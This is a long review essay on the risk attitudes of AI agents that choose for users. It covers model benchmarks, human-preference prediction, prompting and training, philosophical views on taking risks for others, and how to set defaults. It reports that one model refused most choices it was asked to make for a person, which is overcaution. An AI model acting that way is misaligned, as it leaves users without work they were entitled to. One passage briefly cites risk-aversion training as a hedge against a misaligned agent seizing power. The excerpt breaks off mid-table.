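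Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions had to choose between a sure return of 6% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 calculated that the gamble had the higher average return but took the sure return, and wrote that retirees could hardly absorb a shortfall. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious about the pension fund, but they were close to risk-neutral in nearly all the other scenarios. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

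An agent that notices who would bear a loss is closer to what the trader needs, but it is also harder to predict. Showing Opus 5 the sure offers together instead of one at a time shifted its certainty equivalent by about 73 on the 1,000 gamble, while the three other frontier models in that test didn't change at all. (Mikaelson and colleagues' text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but their figures show the opposite.)

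Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to make 69% of the choices it had to make for a person. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Refusing leaves the decision with the user, which may be right for a pension but is useless when an agent has to buy concert tickets before they sell out.

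GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 were also more risk-averse when the stakes were higher. For gambles that pay either half or one and a half times their average, GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at an average of $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% at the low stakes and 24% at the high stakes. A company that tested an agent with a small account could find it noticeably more cautious with a large one. People also become more cautious as stakes rise, so some users might want this.

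### Choosing for someone else

Mikaelson and colleagues also told models whom the tokens were for. When choosing for a person, a model had to estimate what that person would prefer. These are the results with the prize scaled to 1,000:

| Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 1,000 | For the model itself | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 480 | 388 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 455 | 399 |
| GLM-5.2 | 475 | 417 |
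| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 475 | 455 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 482 | 473 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 475 | 474 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 475 | 475 |
| Qwen3 8B | 475 | 475 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 522 | 479 |

Five of the nine models are reliably more cautious for a person than for themselves: Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. When each of the person's tokens was worth $10, Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious, at about 422, and GPT-5.6 didn't change.

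These differences are large enough to change what a user gets. Given a choice between the gamble and a sure 420, Kimi K3 takes the 420 for its user and GPT-5.6 takes the gamble. Someone who switches between agents built on these two models gets a different risk attitude without changing any settings. Nothing in the results suggests that either company chose its model's figure.

When a gamble has no context, Llama 4 Maverick's written reasoning describes the decision maker's risk preferences as unspecified and then fills in a default. That default is sometimes risk-averse and sometimes risk-neutral, depending on the stakes.

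### Guessing what people in four cities would choose

An agent could do better than a single default if it could predict a user's risk attitude from a few facts about her. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested such predictions with survey data from 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each person's city, age, gender, education and income, and asked the models to choose between lotteries as that person would.

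The researchers summarized each set of choices with one number that measures the curvature of the utility function. The table converts the averages of that number into certainty equivalents for a gamble with an even chance of 1,000 or 25, which has the same proportions as the gambles in Sydney and Hong Kong. A risk-neutral person would value this gamble at about 512.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
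|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 367 | 86 | 280 |
| Hong Kong | 233 | 65 | 332 |
| Dhaka | 409 | 212 | 220 |
| Nanjing | 472 | 391 | 438 |

GPT-4o overestimated people's caution in all four cities, even though it was instructed to focus on average payoffs. o1-mini overestimated it in three cities and underestimated it in Hong Kong. Its guesses were closer overall, but still off by 189 in Dhaka, where the whole sample was taxi drivers. The surveys used different lotteries and recruited different kinds of people, so the table doesn't show which city is most risk-tolerant.

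The models' predictions formed a similar bell curve in each city, while the real distributions varied in shape. Song and colleagues conclude that the models apply much the same attitude everywhere. Better models might not predict much more accurately from these facts, since similar facts explained only a small part of the variation in the Global Preference Survey.

The researchers then repeated the test for Hong Kong and Nanjing with instructions in Chinese. The predictions became less accurate in all four comparisons, but the only large change was in GPT-4o's figure for Nanjing, which fell from 391 to 172. o1-mini's figure for Hong Kong rose from 332 to 378, so its answers were riskier in Chinese. Because the figures moved in both directions, a developer can't correct for the language by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had learned too little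 from Chinese text, but they didn't test this.

Both models are long outdated, and their successors probably make different mistakes. An agent that treated everyone as risk-neutral, as GPT-5.6 nearly does, would overvalue this gamble by about 40 for the average person in Nanjing and about 280 for the average person in Hong Kong. The language effect needs retesting on current models because, if it persists, a bilingual user could get a more cautious agent when she types in Chinese.

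### Telling an agent to be cautious

Users who dislike an agent's default risk attitude can ask for a different one, but in early studies such requests didn't work reliably. *LLM economicus?* (2024) had GPT-4 play a teenager and then a senior citizen, and its risk aversion didn't change for either role. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) assigned personalities to GPT-4o, which was risk-neutral by default. This changed how much risk it took, especially when its openness to experience was raised or lowered, but didn't reliably produce a particular attitude.

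Instructions strongly shifted the questionnaire scores of the small models that Wang and colleagues tested. The scores moved in the right direction, but the instructions didn't control how far. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) found the same problem when a model had to choose between a US stock fund and government bonds. Asking for more risk aversion pushed the model toward bonds, but the change wasn't smooth, and the request also activated unrelated concepts inside the model. Adjusting the model's internal features directly gave finer control, but ordinary users can't do that. Someone who wants an agent to value the 1,000 gamble at 400 instead of 475 can type "be a little more careful", but can't be sure the value will end up near 400.

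She also can't check the result by asking the agent how cautious it is. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, changed the internal activity of four small open models while they either filled in personality and risk questionnaires or played two gambling games. In one game the player turns over cards, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon. Each extra card or pump raises both the possible winnings and the chance of losing them.

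Changes based on descriptions of a risk-taking person made the models describe themselves as bolder in 31 of 40 tests, but didn't reliably make them play more boldly in any of 40 tests of play. Changes based on the model's own past choices in one of two games affected play in all 16 tests but hardly affected how the models described themselves, and only 7% of the effect carried over to the other game. By combining the two kinds of change, Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model describe itself as bold while playing cautiously, or the reverse.

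The method is more invasive than anything a user would do, though the researchers saw a similar pattern with ordinary prompts. Models with seven or eight billion parameters may also be less coherent than the much larger ones behind commercial agents. Even so, switching an agent from "balanced" to "careful" on a settings screen could change how it talks without changing its purchases, so the developer would have to test the purchases too.

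### From a written rule to behavior

Developers can also write down the attitude they want, as OpenAI does with its rules on irreversible actions. The gambles above don't test whether a model follows such rules, because losing tokens is not like deleting the only copy of a file. But an experiment on a different kind of caution gives some idea of what happens when developers train a model on a written description of its character.

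Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short descriptions in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They wanted AI agents to be cautious about the agents' *own* resources. A misaligned agent that gains little from extra resources has less reason to risk seizing power, and people could more easily pay it to cooperate. The descriptions specified how cautious to be with an exponential utility function, which gives a gamble with payoff X dollars a certainty equivalent of

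CE = −100 · ln(average of e^(−X/100))

An agent with this attitude values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, an even chance of $1,000 at about $69, and an even chance of $1 million still at about $69. It would never give up a sure $70 for a coin flip that might pay nothing, however large the prize. That may be reassuring in an agent that could otherwise gamble on taking control, but it would be a terrible way to manage someone's savings.

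The researchers put each description in a model's instructions and then trained a copy of the model to behave the same way without it. They did this with two sizes each of Qwen and Gemma, two families of open models. All four models followed the description when it was in their instructions. After training, the Gemma models nearly matched their instructed versions on the main test, while the Qwen models improved much less. The same description can therefore produce different attitudes in different models.

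The larger Gemma model learned to be cautious, but not to the right degree. When Dhoot and colleagues gave it gambles close to the point where it should be indifferent, it was too cautious on every one. In the Gemma models, the training also carried over, more weakly, to decisions about a user's money. A developer who makes agents cautious about their own resources for safety reasons may therefore accidentally make them too cautious for their users. The developer would need to test decisions about the agent's resources separately from decisions about the user's money.

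Training a model toward a numerical level of risk aversion can be more exact. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two targets, one almost risk-neutral and one risk-averse, and its portfolio choices matched both closely. Wang and colleagues also found further training more stable and effective than instructions. Training is thus the most dependable way to change an agent's risk attitude, and because developers control it and most users don't, the developer's choice of default matters more.

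### When an agent can run out of money

An agent's circumstances can also change how much risk it takes, as they do for people. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this using a "survival bandit", in which an agent makes a series of choices between uncertain payoffs and must stop early if it runs out of resources. Stopping early may not hurt the agent and the person it works for equally, which can make the agent more cautious or bolder than that person would want.

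Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and ten jobs to do, each worth a sure 10. It could do the first job in a riskier way, with an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100. If it loses, it has to stop, and the other nine jobs go undone. The gamble would bring the total to either 240 or −100, an average of 70, so a risk-neutral agent turns it down for the sure 100. But its user could start a second agent to finish the other jobs. Her total after a loss would then be −10, and the average would be 115, so if she is risk-neutral too, she would want the agent to gamble.

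The error can also make an agent take too much risk. An agent with only 20 left in its budget might face an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 100, with the user's card covering any loss beyond the budget. If the agent counts only its own budget, it can lose no more than 20, so the gamble appears to gain 20 on average. But the user could lose the full 100, so she would lose 20 on average.

Both agents are risk-neutral and estimate the odds correctly, so a price list of gambles wouldn't reveal either problem. A more cautious setting would make the first agent's mistake worse. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose ways to reduce such distortions. In these two examples, each agent would only need to count gains and losses as they affect its user, including the jobs another agent could finish and the debts her card would have to cover.

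## Choosing for one person whose risk attitude is unknown

An agent can account for every gain and loss to its user and still not know how cautious she would want it to be. Doctors, trustees and relatives face the same problem when they make risky choices for other people. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the example of two treatments for a life-threatening illness. One shortens the patient's life by two years for certain. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The second takes away fewer years on average, 1.8 against 2, but a patient who values every year equally could still reasonably prefer the first. If she can't choose for herself, somebody else has to decide how much weight to give to avoiding the worst outcome.

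### Permissive, required and deferential

Thoma distinguishes three views of what someone choosing for a patient should do. On the permissive view, he may use any rational risk attitude, including his own. On the required view, everyone who chooses for someone else must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or strong caution, whatever the other person's attitude is. On the deferential view, he should use the patient's attitude, or his best guess at it after a reasonable effort to find out.

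Intuitions differ here. Buchak (2017) holds in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that we must defer to a person's risk attitude when we know it. Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to take less risk for other people than they would take for themselves, even when they are rational and well informed.

One argument for deferring to a person's risk attitude is that it helps determine which gambles are in her interest, so the certain loss of two years really is better for a cautious patient. Another is that respect for her autonomy requires deference. Mogensen adds that someone who substitutes his own attitude for hers does something close to paternalism, and may have less excuse than an ordinary paternalist, who at least believes he knows better. In this case both attitudes may be equally reasonable.

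Bovens argues that the choice should be left to the decision-maker because he has to answer for the result, and may refuse to risk being responsible for a disaster. Thoma replies that if the risk attitude is his to choose, it is unclear why he may only be more cautious than the patient and never bolder. Bovens's argument is also harder to apply to AI agents, which aren't troubled by a client's lost savings as a person would be. Their developers do have something to lose, and Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the permissive view allows the developer's own attitude to count.

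### Representatives and tools

How far an agent should defer to its user's risk attitude may depend on its job. Clatterbuck and colleagues count attorneys and personal assistants as representatives, whose actions other people treat as the client's own. Doctors and travel agents are closer to tools, because people use them to get a good result. An AI assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in its user's name is a representative, and it misrepresents her if it takes risks she would never take. The developer of an AI tool could instead test which risk attitudes work best, publish the track records and let users choose between versions.

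The distinction applies better to tasks than to products, because the same agent can do both jobs. If an agent negotiates a freelancer's fee and then picks a fund for the money, it represents her to the client but not to the fund.

It rests on a disagreement about what risk attitudes are. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's savings on a very risky bet, which pays off and leaves her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. She has lost nothing she values if her caution was only a means of getting money, but if she also cares about the risks themselves, the adviser deprived her of something even though she ended up richer.

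Thoma argues that the case for deference depends heavily on why people have the risk attitudes they do. If they value or dislike risks in themselves, every reason to respect their tastes is also a reason to respect their risk attitudes. If their risk attitudes are only means to other goals, an agent that pursues a user's goals with a different but reasonable attitude is still pursuing her good. The remaining argument for deference is that we should respect how people want things done as well as what they want, but it has limits. For example, handing a shopper the right-hand one of two identical lettuces doesn't wrong him, even if he always takes the left-hand one.

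Caution about one's life savings surely matters more than a habit with lettuces. It may be part of someone's character or a settled decision about how to live. But even a cautious person might want someone bolder to act for her, as a shy person might hire a pushy lawyer. People may also have both kinds of attitude at once, and Thoma warns that the two would be hard to tell apart in practice.

An agent that knows its user's attitude can usually follow it without resolving any of this. If her attitude matters in itself, ignoring it harms her. If it is only a means, it is still one of the reasonable means, so she has no reason to complain when the agent follows it. The exception is a user who wants her agent to be bolder or more careful than she is, and she can tell it so. An agent that is new to a user can't follow her attitude because it doesn't yet know what it is.

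### The most cautious attitude within reason

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, we should choose for a person as he would choose for himself if we know his risk attitude. Otherwise, we should assume that he has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

Buchak's first example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either for yourself, but she thinks you should give him ice, and that he could fault you for choosing heat even if it worked and he would have chosen it himself. If a pulled muscle were very unlikely, though, refusing him heat would be unreasonable.

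She contrasts this with buying him ice cream. If you don't know which flavor he likes, you can choose chocolate because most people prefer it. But she thinks the fact that most people would accept a risk is not a strong enough reason to take it for him if a sizable minority would refuse.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) adds the case of a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. She would need everyone's permission to set off without fixing them, but not to arrive late because she stopped to fix them, even if it turned out that all the passengers would rather have taken the risk.

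How cautious is "within reason"? Buchak offers a speculative figure. It is not unreasonable, she thinks, to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that is close to the limit. Mogensen turns this into a value of the risk function in Buchak's theory. The better half gets a weight of r(0.5) and the worse half gets the rest, so

1 − r(0.5) = 5 × r(0.5)

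and r(0.5) = 1/6. For a user who values money in proportion to the amount, an even chance of 1,000 or nothing is then worth 1,000/6, or about 167. Caring *only* about the worst outcome would make the gamble worth nothing, and Buchak rules that out as unreasonable.

The value can fall below 167 for some people, because the limit applies only to how they weight outcomes, not to how much money matters to them. For a user who owns 500 and has logarithmic utility, the same weights give 500 × 3^(1/6) − 500, or about 100.

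By Buchak's account, this attitude is far more cautious than most people's. An agent that adopted it would take a sure 170 over an even chance of 1,000 for any user it knew nothing about. The rule is less cautious about small, repeated errands, because she thinks we should judge a series of choices as a whole. In the earlier example of a hundred choices between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10, each gamble on its own is worth only 1.67 at the outer limit. But with a smooth risk function that fits the limit, r(p) = p^2.585, the whole series of gambles is worth about 460, more than the 400 from the sure sums, so even the most cautious reasonable user would want the gambles.

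The choice also depends on what counts as knowing someone's attitude. Buchak leaves open whether it takes knowledge, consent or sufficient evidence, and she allows that reliable facts about people of the same age or nationality could be enough. Such facts will rarely be enough, because country, age, sex and mathematical skill together explain only about 17% of the variation in risk attitudes in the Global Preference Survey.

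Read strictly, the rule can also make the agent's estimate jump suddenly. If the agent has fairly good but insufficient evidence that a user values the gamble at 450, it must act as though she valued it at 167. One more answer from her could then raise the figure to 450. Buchak criticizes the precautionary principle in environmental policy for this kind of jump, where a small change in the facts produces a large change in what to do. A gentler version would have the agent assume the most cautious attitude that its evidence leaves plausible. If the evidence put her between 350 and 500, the agent would act on 350, and the figure would change gradually as it learned more.

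### Gains that never happen

The main objection is that missing a gain can be as bad for someone as suffering a loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a financial planner who is more cautious than the client. The client is less likely to lose savings but also less likely to make a large profit, and future income is money just as savings are. They compare the choice of a default to the choice between two tuberculosis tests. One misses 10% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, while the other misses 1% and wrongly flags 10%. Most people would prefer the second test because an untreated infection is worse than an unnecessary treatment. That ranking depends on how much harm each error does, whereas under the Risk Principle wrongful boldness counts as the worse error before anyone has compared the harms.

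Buchak raises a version of this objection herself and says she doesn't know why there should be an asymmetry. She relies on our practice of complaining about risks taken without our permission but mostly not about excessive care.

Her examples support this less firmly than they seem to. In the carpool example, being late means losing a few minutes, while a crash without seatbelts could kill somebody. Comparing the harms of the two errors is enough to justify fixing the seatbelts, so the example doesn't show that we need a special rule favoring caution. The sore shoulder is a better test because either mistake leaves the acquaintance in pain. But he is already in moderate pain, and only heat could make it worse. Perhaps we object to making his pain worse rather than to risk itself. When an agent chooses between a sure 300 and an even chance of 1,000, neither option would leave the user worse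 off than before.

Another defense, which Thoma reports from Buchak's later work, treats a person's possible future selves like different people with competing claims and gives the worst-off self the strongest claim. Buchak (2026) has since developed a general link between taking risks for someone and distributing benefits and burdens among people. Thoma objects that if the worst-off future self has a special claim, it should have that claim even when we know the person is bold. That would make it hard to justify the half of the Risk Principle that requires us to defer to a person's known risk attitude.

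The best reply is probably that when the agent doesn't know what the user wants, the safe option usually leaves more of the decision to her. If the agent takes a sure 300, she can still bet it, but if it gambles and loses, she can't take the bet back. This explains why the driver needs permission for one thing and not the other, and it doesn't require losses to matter more than gains. The reply fails where the chance of gain expires. Somebody whose pension sat in cash for thirty years can't go back and buy shares, and concert tickets sell out. In those cases the cautious choice is final too, so this is no reason to prefer it.

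Caution also looks less compelling when every option is bad. *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht, 2021) argues that it is sometimes permissible to pick a riskier option for someone else even if it doesn't have the highest expected utility, and that this is easier to justify when the person is vulnerable and has only bad options. The tenant who was short of rent is one example, because a sure 200 wouldn't save his home but an even chance of 300 might.

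The Risk Principle can handle this tenant's case if the agent knows about the rent. Winning gets a weight of only 1/6, but the gamble is still better for him if keeping his home is worth more than six times as much as an extra 200 after an eviction. An agent that knew only the sums of money would take the 200. Jonker, whom Thoma also discusses, draws the opposite conclusion from vulnerability and thinks it gives us especially strong reasons for caution when we don't know someone's attitude. Both can be right about different people, since a further loss may ruin one poor person while another already faces ruin and has little left to protect.

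### What each mistake costs

Suppose an agent must choose for its user between a sure 300 and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. It knows only that she values the gamble at either 500 or 250. If she values it at 500 and the agent takes the sure 300, she loses 200 by her own valuation. If she values it at 250 and the agent gambles, she loses 50.

Let q be the probability that she is the bolder kind of user. Taking the money loses 200q on average, and gambling loses 50(1 − q). To minimize the average loss, the agent should gamble when q exceeds 0.2. If the sure amount is 450 instead, taking it loses 50 if she is bold, and gambling loses 200 if she is cautious, so the agent should gamble only when q exceeds 0.8.

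A different rule, minimax regret, ignores q and picks the option with the smallest maximum loss. When the sure amount is 300, it picks the gamble, whose maximum loss is 50. When the sure amount is 450, it picks the sure money, because that option now has the smaller maximum loss. The Risk Principle picks the sure money in both cases.

| Sure offer | Cost of wrongful caution | Cost of wrongful boldness | Risk Principle | Minimax regret | Smallest average loss |
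|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 50 | Take it | Gamble | Gamble if q is above 20% |
| 450 | 50 | 200 | Take it | Take it | Gamble if q is above 80% |

If both kinds of user are equally likely, an agent following the Risk Principle loses an average of 100 on the first offer and 25 on the second. An agent using minimax regret loses an average of 25 on each. An agent that always gambled would lose the same total as the one following the Risk Principle, but its larger loss would come on the second offer.

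In this example, an agent that minimizes the average loss values the gamble at 500q + 250(1 − q), the weighted average of the two valuations. An agent that uses minimax regret values it at the midpoint, 375, which equals the weighted average only when q is one half. The midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest valuations. If a few users might value the gamble at 700, the midpoint rises to 475 and the agent starts refusing a sure 450, however rare those users are. So minimax regret makes sense for a developer with no idea of the proportions, but it ignores any information the developer does have about them.

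The strict form of the Risk Principle does worst when the alternative to the gamble is a sure 200. Both kinds of user would rather gamble, but the agent takes the 200 because it treats the gamble as worth only 167. This leaves a cautious user worse off by 50 and a bold one by 300, without protecting either. The gentler version avoids this, because an agent that knows its user values the gamble at 250 or more has no reason to treat it as worth 167.

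These comparisons assume that a loss of 50 counts the same for every user, which is doubtful if some users are cautious because they are poor. If each unit of money matters four times as much to them, wrongful boldness counts as a loss of 200 when the alternative is a sure 300, and the agent should gamble only if q is above 50%. When the alternative is a sure 450, the threshold rises to about 94%. As the cautious user's losses come to matter more, minimizing the average loss gives nearly the same advice as the Risk Principle. This applies to the seatbelt example, but mostly not to booking a cheap flight.

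The calculation also measures each loss by the user's own valuation of the gamble. That is natural if her risk attitude is part of what is good for her. But if it is only a means to her good, an agent that uses a different reasonable attitude hasn't clearly made her worse off, and the table measures how much she would object to the choice more than how much it harms her.

The agent can also ask the user about their risk attitude. When the two kinds of user are equally likely, the better guess loses an average of 25 on either offer, so an honest answer is worth at most 25. If the sure offer is 375, even the best guess loses about 63, and the answer is worth that much. To avoid pestering the user, the agent should therefore save its questions for large sums and for offers near the point where its choice would switch.

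### How people choose for one another

People don't seem to have a general rule for taking risks on others' behalf that an agent could copy. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. It did find differences within particular kinds of decision. For instance, people tend to accept less risk for others in medical decisions.

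A second meta-analysis, by Polman and Wu in 2020, found an average difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation. It also found that people's predictions of what others would choose were only weakly related to what they then chose for them. Thoma takes this as evidence that people don't follow a strong norm of deference. They don't follow a strong norm of caution either. Of her three views, only the permissive one doesn't imply that people regularly fail in their duty when they choose for others.

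Most of these studies used students or other people with no training in such choices. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments with 1,337 people working in Norway, including financial advisers at a trade union and leaders at a hospital. Participants imagined making decisions about pensions, layoffs or salary negotiations, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. There was again no consistent difference between deciding for oneself and deciding for someone else, although each experiment could have missed a small one.

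The wording of the choice had a much clearer effect. In all four experiments, people took more risk when the same outcomes appeared as losses instead of gains. An agent that learned from professionals' decisions could do the same, taking different risks with a pension depending on whether someone described the result as money kept or money lost.

*Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?* reports laboratory experiments in which people took more risk with an anonymous stranger's money than with their own, and more than they believed the stranger would take. Some of the language models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested instead became more cautious when choosing for a person, which doesn't match any general human habit.

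Deference does better on the separate question of what people want from someone who chooses for them. Clients tend to prefer financial advisers whose attitude to risk resembles their own. Advisers are mostly willing to follow the investment profile a client picks, but clients often find that their adviser has not followed it. People attach very different amounts of risk to the same label, so an adviser can follow "balanced" in good faith and still take more or less risk than the client meant. A settings page that offers "careful", "balanced" and "bold" would have the same problem unless it explained what each option does.

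People also seem to agree, up to a point, on how one ought to choose for others. Mukherjee and Tracy (2022) found clear norms when they asked impartial observers which risky options someone should pick for another person. People who chose for others tended to follow those norms. But when the recipients handed out bonuses, they rewarded good luck rather than adherence to the norms.

Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, found something similar that bears on the Risk Principle. One participant chose between a lottery and a safe asset on behalf of a second, who then divided money between the chooser and a third person. The second participant blamed the chooser for the lottery's outcome even when the chooser had picked the safe asset. So choosing cautiously does not protect the chooser from blame. Buchak can reply that her principle concerns *reasonable* complaints, and that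 this one isn't reasonable because nobody controls a lottery. Still, a developer who makes an agent cautious to avoid complaints may get them anyway, from users who can see what the gamble would have paid.

Blame of this kind also causes problems in training. If users rate an agent's choices after seeing the results, the ratings will partly reward luck, and an agent trained on them could drift toward whichever risks happened to turn out well. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad outcome the agent should tell the user how likely it was, for example 20%, and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that. It would have to ask after good outcomes too, because winning may distort a user's judgment of the gamble as much as losing does.

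## Choosing one setting for many people who disagree

An agent that misjudges one user's risk tolerance harms one person, but a developer's default applies a single guess to everyone who never changes the setting. The developer therefore has to decide whose attitudes toward risk to count and how to combine them into one number.

### Whose attitudes count

The narrowest option is to base the default on the risk tolerance of people who use the agent now. They bear most of the consequences, and the developer can learn about them from its own records. But early users may be more willing to take risks, so a default that suits them could be too risky for later users, who could be far more numerous. Counting everyone who might use the agent corrects for this, but it gives a say to people who may never use it.

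The choice can change the default noticeably. Based on estimates from the 30-country student experiments, a person with about the American level of pessimism would value a 50% chance of winning 1,000 at 431, while a person from one of the boldest countries would value it at 548. Suppose an agent is available in one country of each kind, and everyone within a country has the same risk tolerance. The cautious country has 100 million people and 30 million users, and the bold one has 200 million people and 10 million users.

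| What the developer counts | Weight of the cautious country | Average value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 509 |
| Users | 75% | 460 |
| Decisions, if users in the cautious country make ten times as many each | 97% | 435 |

An agent set to the population's average would turn down a sure 480 and gamble, while one set to the users' average would take the money. Real products may well show the same difference, because people in rich countries have generally taken up AI faster than people in poor ones, and several of the studies above found more risk taking in poorer countries. Where both hold, counting only users makes the default more cautious than counting everyone.

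Giving each decision equal weight when setting the default keeps the average mismatch per decision low, but it gives heavy users more say. Heavy users are also the most likely to find the settings page and change a default they dislike. Occasional users are more likely to keep whatever the developer chose, which is a reason to give each person equal weight instead.

Some agents also create risks for people who never chose to use them. A self-driving car endangers pedestrians as well as its passengers, and an agent that invests a couple's joint savings can lose the money of the partner who didn't install it. A user's attitude toward risk should determine how much risk an agent takes with her own time and money, but it is hard to see why it should determine how much risk a pedestrian bears. A developer setting a default can reasonably consider only users when the agent books cheap flights,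 but not when it drives a car.

### Whom each rule overrules

Suppose the developer has settled on 100 people and knows what sure amount each would accept in place of an even chance of 1,000. Ten value the gamble at 170, close to the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable. Another 35 value it at 300, 30 at 450, and 25 at 600.

One rule takes the average and another takes the median, the value in the middle of the ranking. A third adopts the attitude of the most cautious reasonable person, as Buchak's Risk Principle would require for someone whose attitude is unknown. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal, which Mogensen discusses, is to average people's risk functions but give more weight to the more cautious. If everyone values money in proportion to the amount, the result is a weighted average of their prices for the gamble. The table counts each person in the two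 cautious groups twice. The developer could also let people vote for one of the four settings.

| Rule | Default | Overruled at a sure 200 | Overruled at a sure 380 | Overruled at a sure 430 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious reasonable person | 170 | 90 | 55 | 55 |
| Vote among the four settings | 300 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Average weighted toward caution | 365 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| Average | 407 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
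| Median | 450 | 10 | 45 | 45 |

When the sure offer is 200, the most cautious setting overrules 90 people to satisfy ten. Its defenders would reply that those ten have the stronger complaint, because the agent would otherwise take a risk on their behalf that they reject.

Setting the agent to the median never overrules more than half of the users, but it doesn't account for how much each of them minds. When the sure amount is 430, an agent set to the median gambles, which costs the 45 more cautious people a total of 7,150 by their own valuations. An agent set to the average takes the money, which costs the 55 bolder people a total of 4,850. In this model, the average always gives the smaller total loss and the median always overrules fewer people, so the choice depends on which matters more. As with a single unknown user, these totals understate the losses of people who are cautious because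 they are poor.

The average is also easier to manipulate than the median. If the 25 boldest people claimed to value the gamble at 1,000, the average would rise from 407 to 507, while the median would stay at 450. A developer that tells users it will average their self-reported attitudes gives them a reason to exaggerate.

Voting can also go against the majority's preference. The setting of 300 wins because it has the largest single group behind it, but 55 of the 100 people would rather have 450. A series of head-to-head votes would pick 450, the median. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* shows that in single choices, combining people's preferences tends to amplify the majority's pattern. A default is an extreme case, since a 55% majority can determine every decision.

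Voting on two linked choices separately can produce a pattern of preferences that hardly any voter has. Suppose five people vote on Allais's two choices. Two pick the safer option both times and two pick the riskier option both times, and both patterns fit expected utility theory. The fifth takes the sure $1 million in the first choice but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million in the second. The sure $1 million wins by three votes to two, and so does the 10% chance of $5 million. The group therefore has the Allais preferences, although only one of its five members does. A developer that let users vote on each type of decision separately could likewise end up with an agent whose overall attitude to risk almost none of them share.

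### Standing in for one user or for all of them

All of these rules fit the default to individual users. Thoma's work on *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, which she presented at the Global Priorities Institute, frames the choice differently. An artificial agent acts on somebody's behalf, but it often isn't clear whose. It may represent its user, or someone who controls many agents and answers for all their decisions together, such as a developer or a regulator. Thoma calls this ambiguity the moral proxy problem.

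Thoma's main example is a rescue center that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average (1.5 versus 1), but she thinks a human coordinator who faced this choice once could reasonably send the team to the first.

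A developer that programs rescue systems chooses for every such case at once. Over 100 independent cases, the safe policy saves exactly 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Always choosing the safe option now looks unreasonably cautious. The same is true when a car must choose between a 0.3% chance of killing one person and a 0.1% chance of killing two. A driver might choose the first option to avoid any chance of killing two people, but over 100,000 such situations that policy would kill 300 people on average instead of 200.

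The strength of this argument depends on the size of the advantage as well as the number of cases. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%. Over 100 cases, the risky policy then saves 102 people on average, but it does worse than the safe one about 46% of the time. Reducing that figure to 5% would take roughly 14,000 cases. Many everyday choices between a safe and a risky option are this close, so a developer can't assume that the risky policy will almost certainly do better just because there are many users.

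The usual way of building artificial agents already favors the aggregate view. Designers specify a measure of success and train the agent to maximize its average, which makes the agent risk-neutral about that measure. Thoma argues that designers who do this are tacitly treating the agent as a stand-in for the developer rather than the user.

### A hundred bets

The same contrast is easier to examine with money. A coin flip that wins 1,000 or loses 750 has an average gain of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 750 = 125, but many people would refuse it. The average student in the 30-country experiments counted a loss 1.94 times as heavily as an equal gain, so a loss of 750 would weigh as much as a gain of 1,455. The p-squared user gives a 50% chance of doing better a weight of only 0.25, and so values the bet at −750 + 0.25 × 1,750, or about −313.

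Repetition changes the picture. A hundred bets lose money overall only if the coin comes up right 42 times or fewer.

| Independent bets | Average total gain | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 38% |
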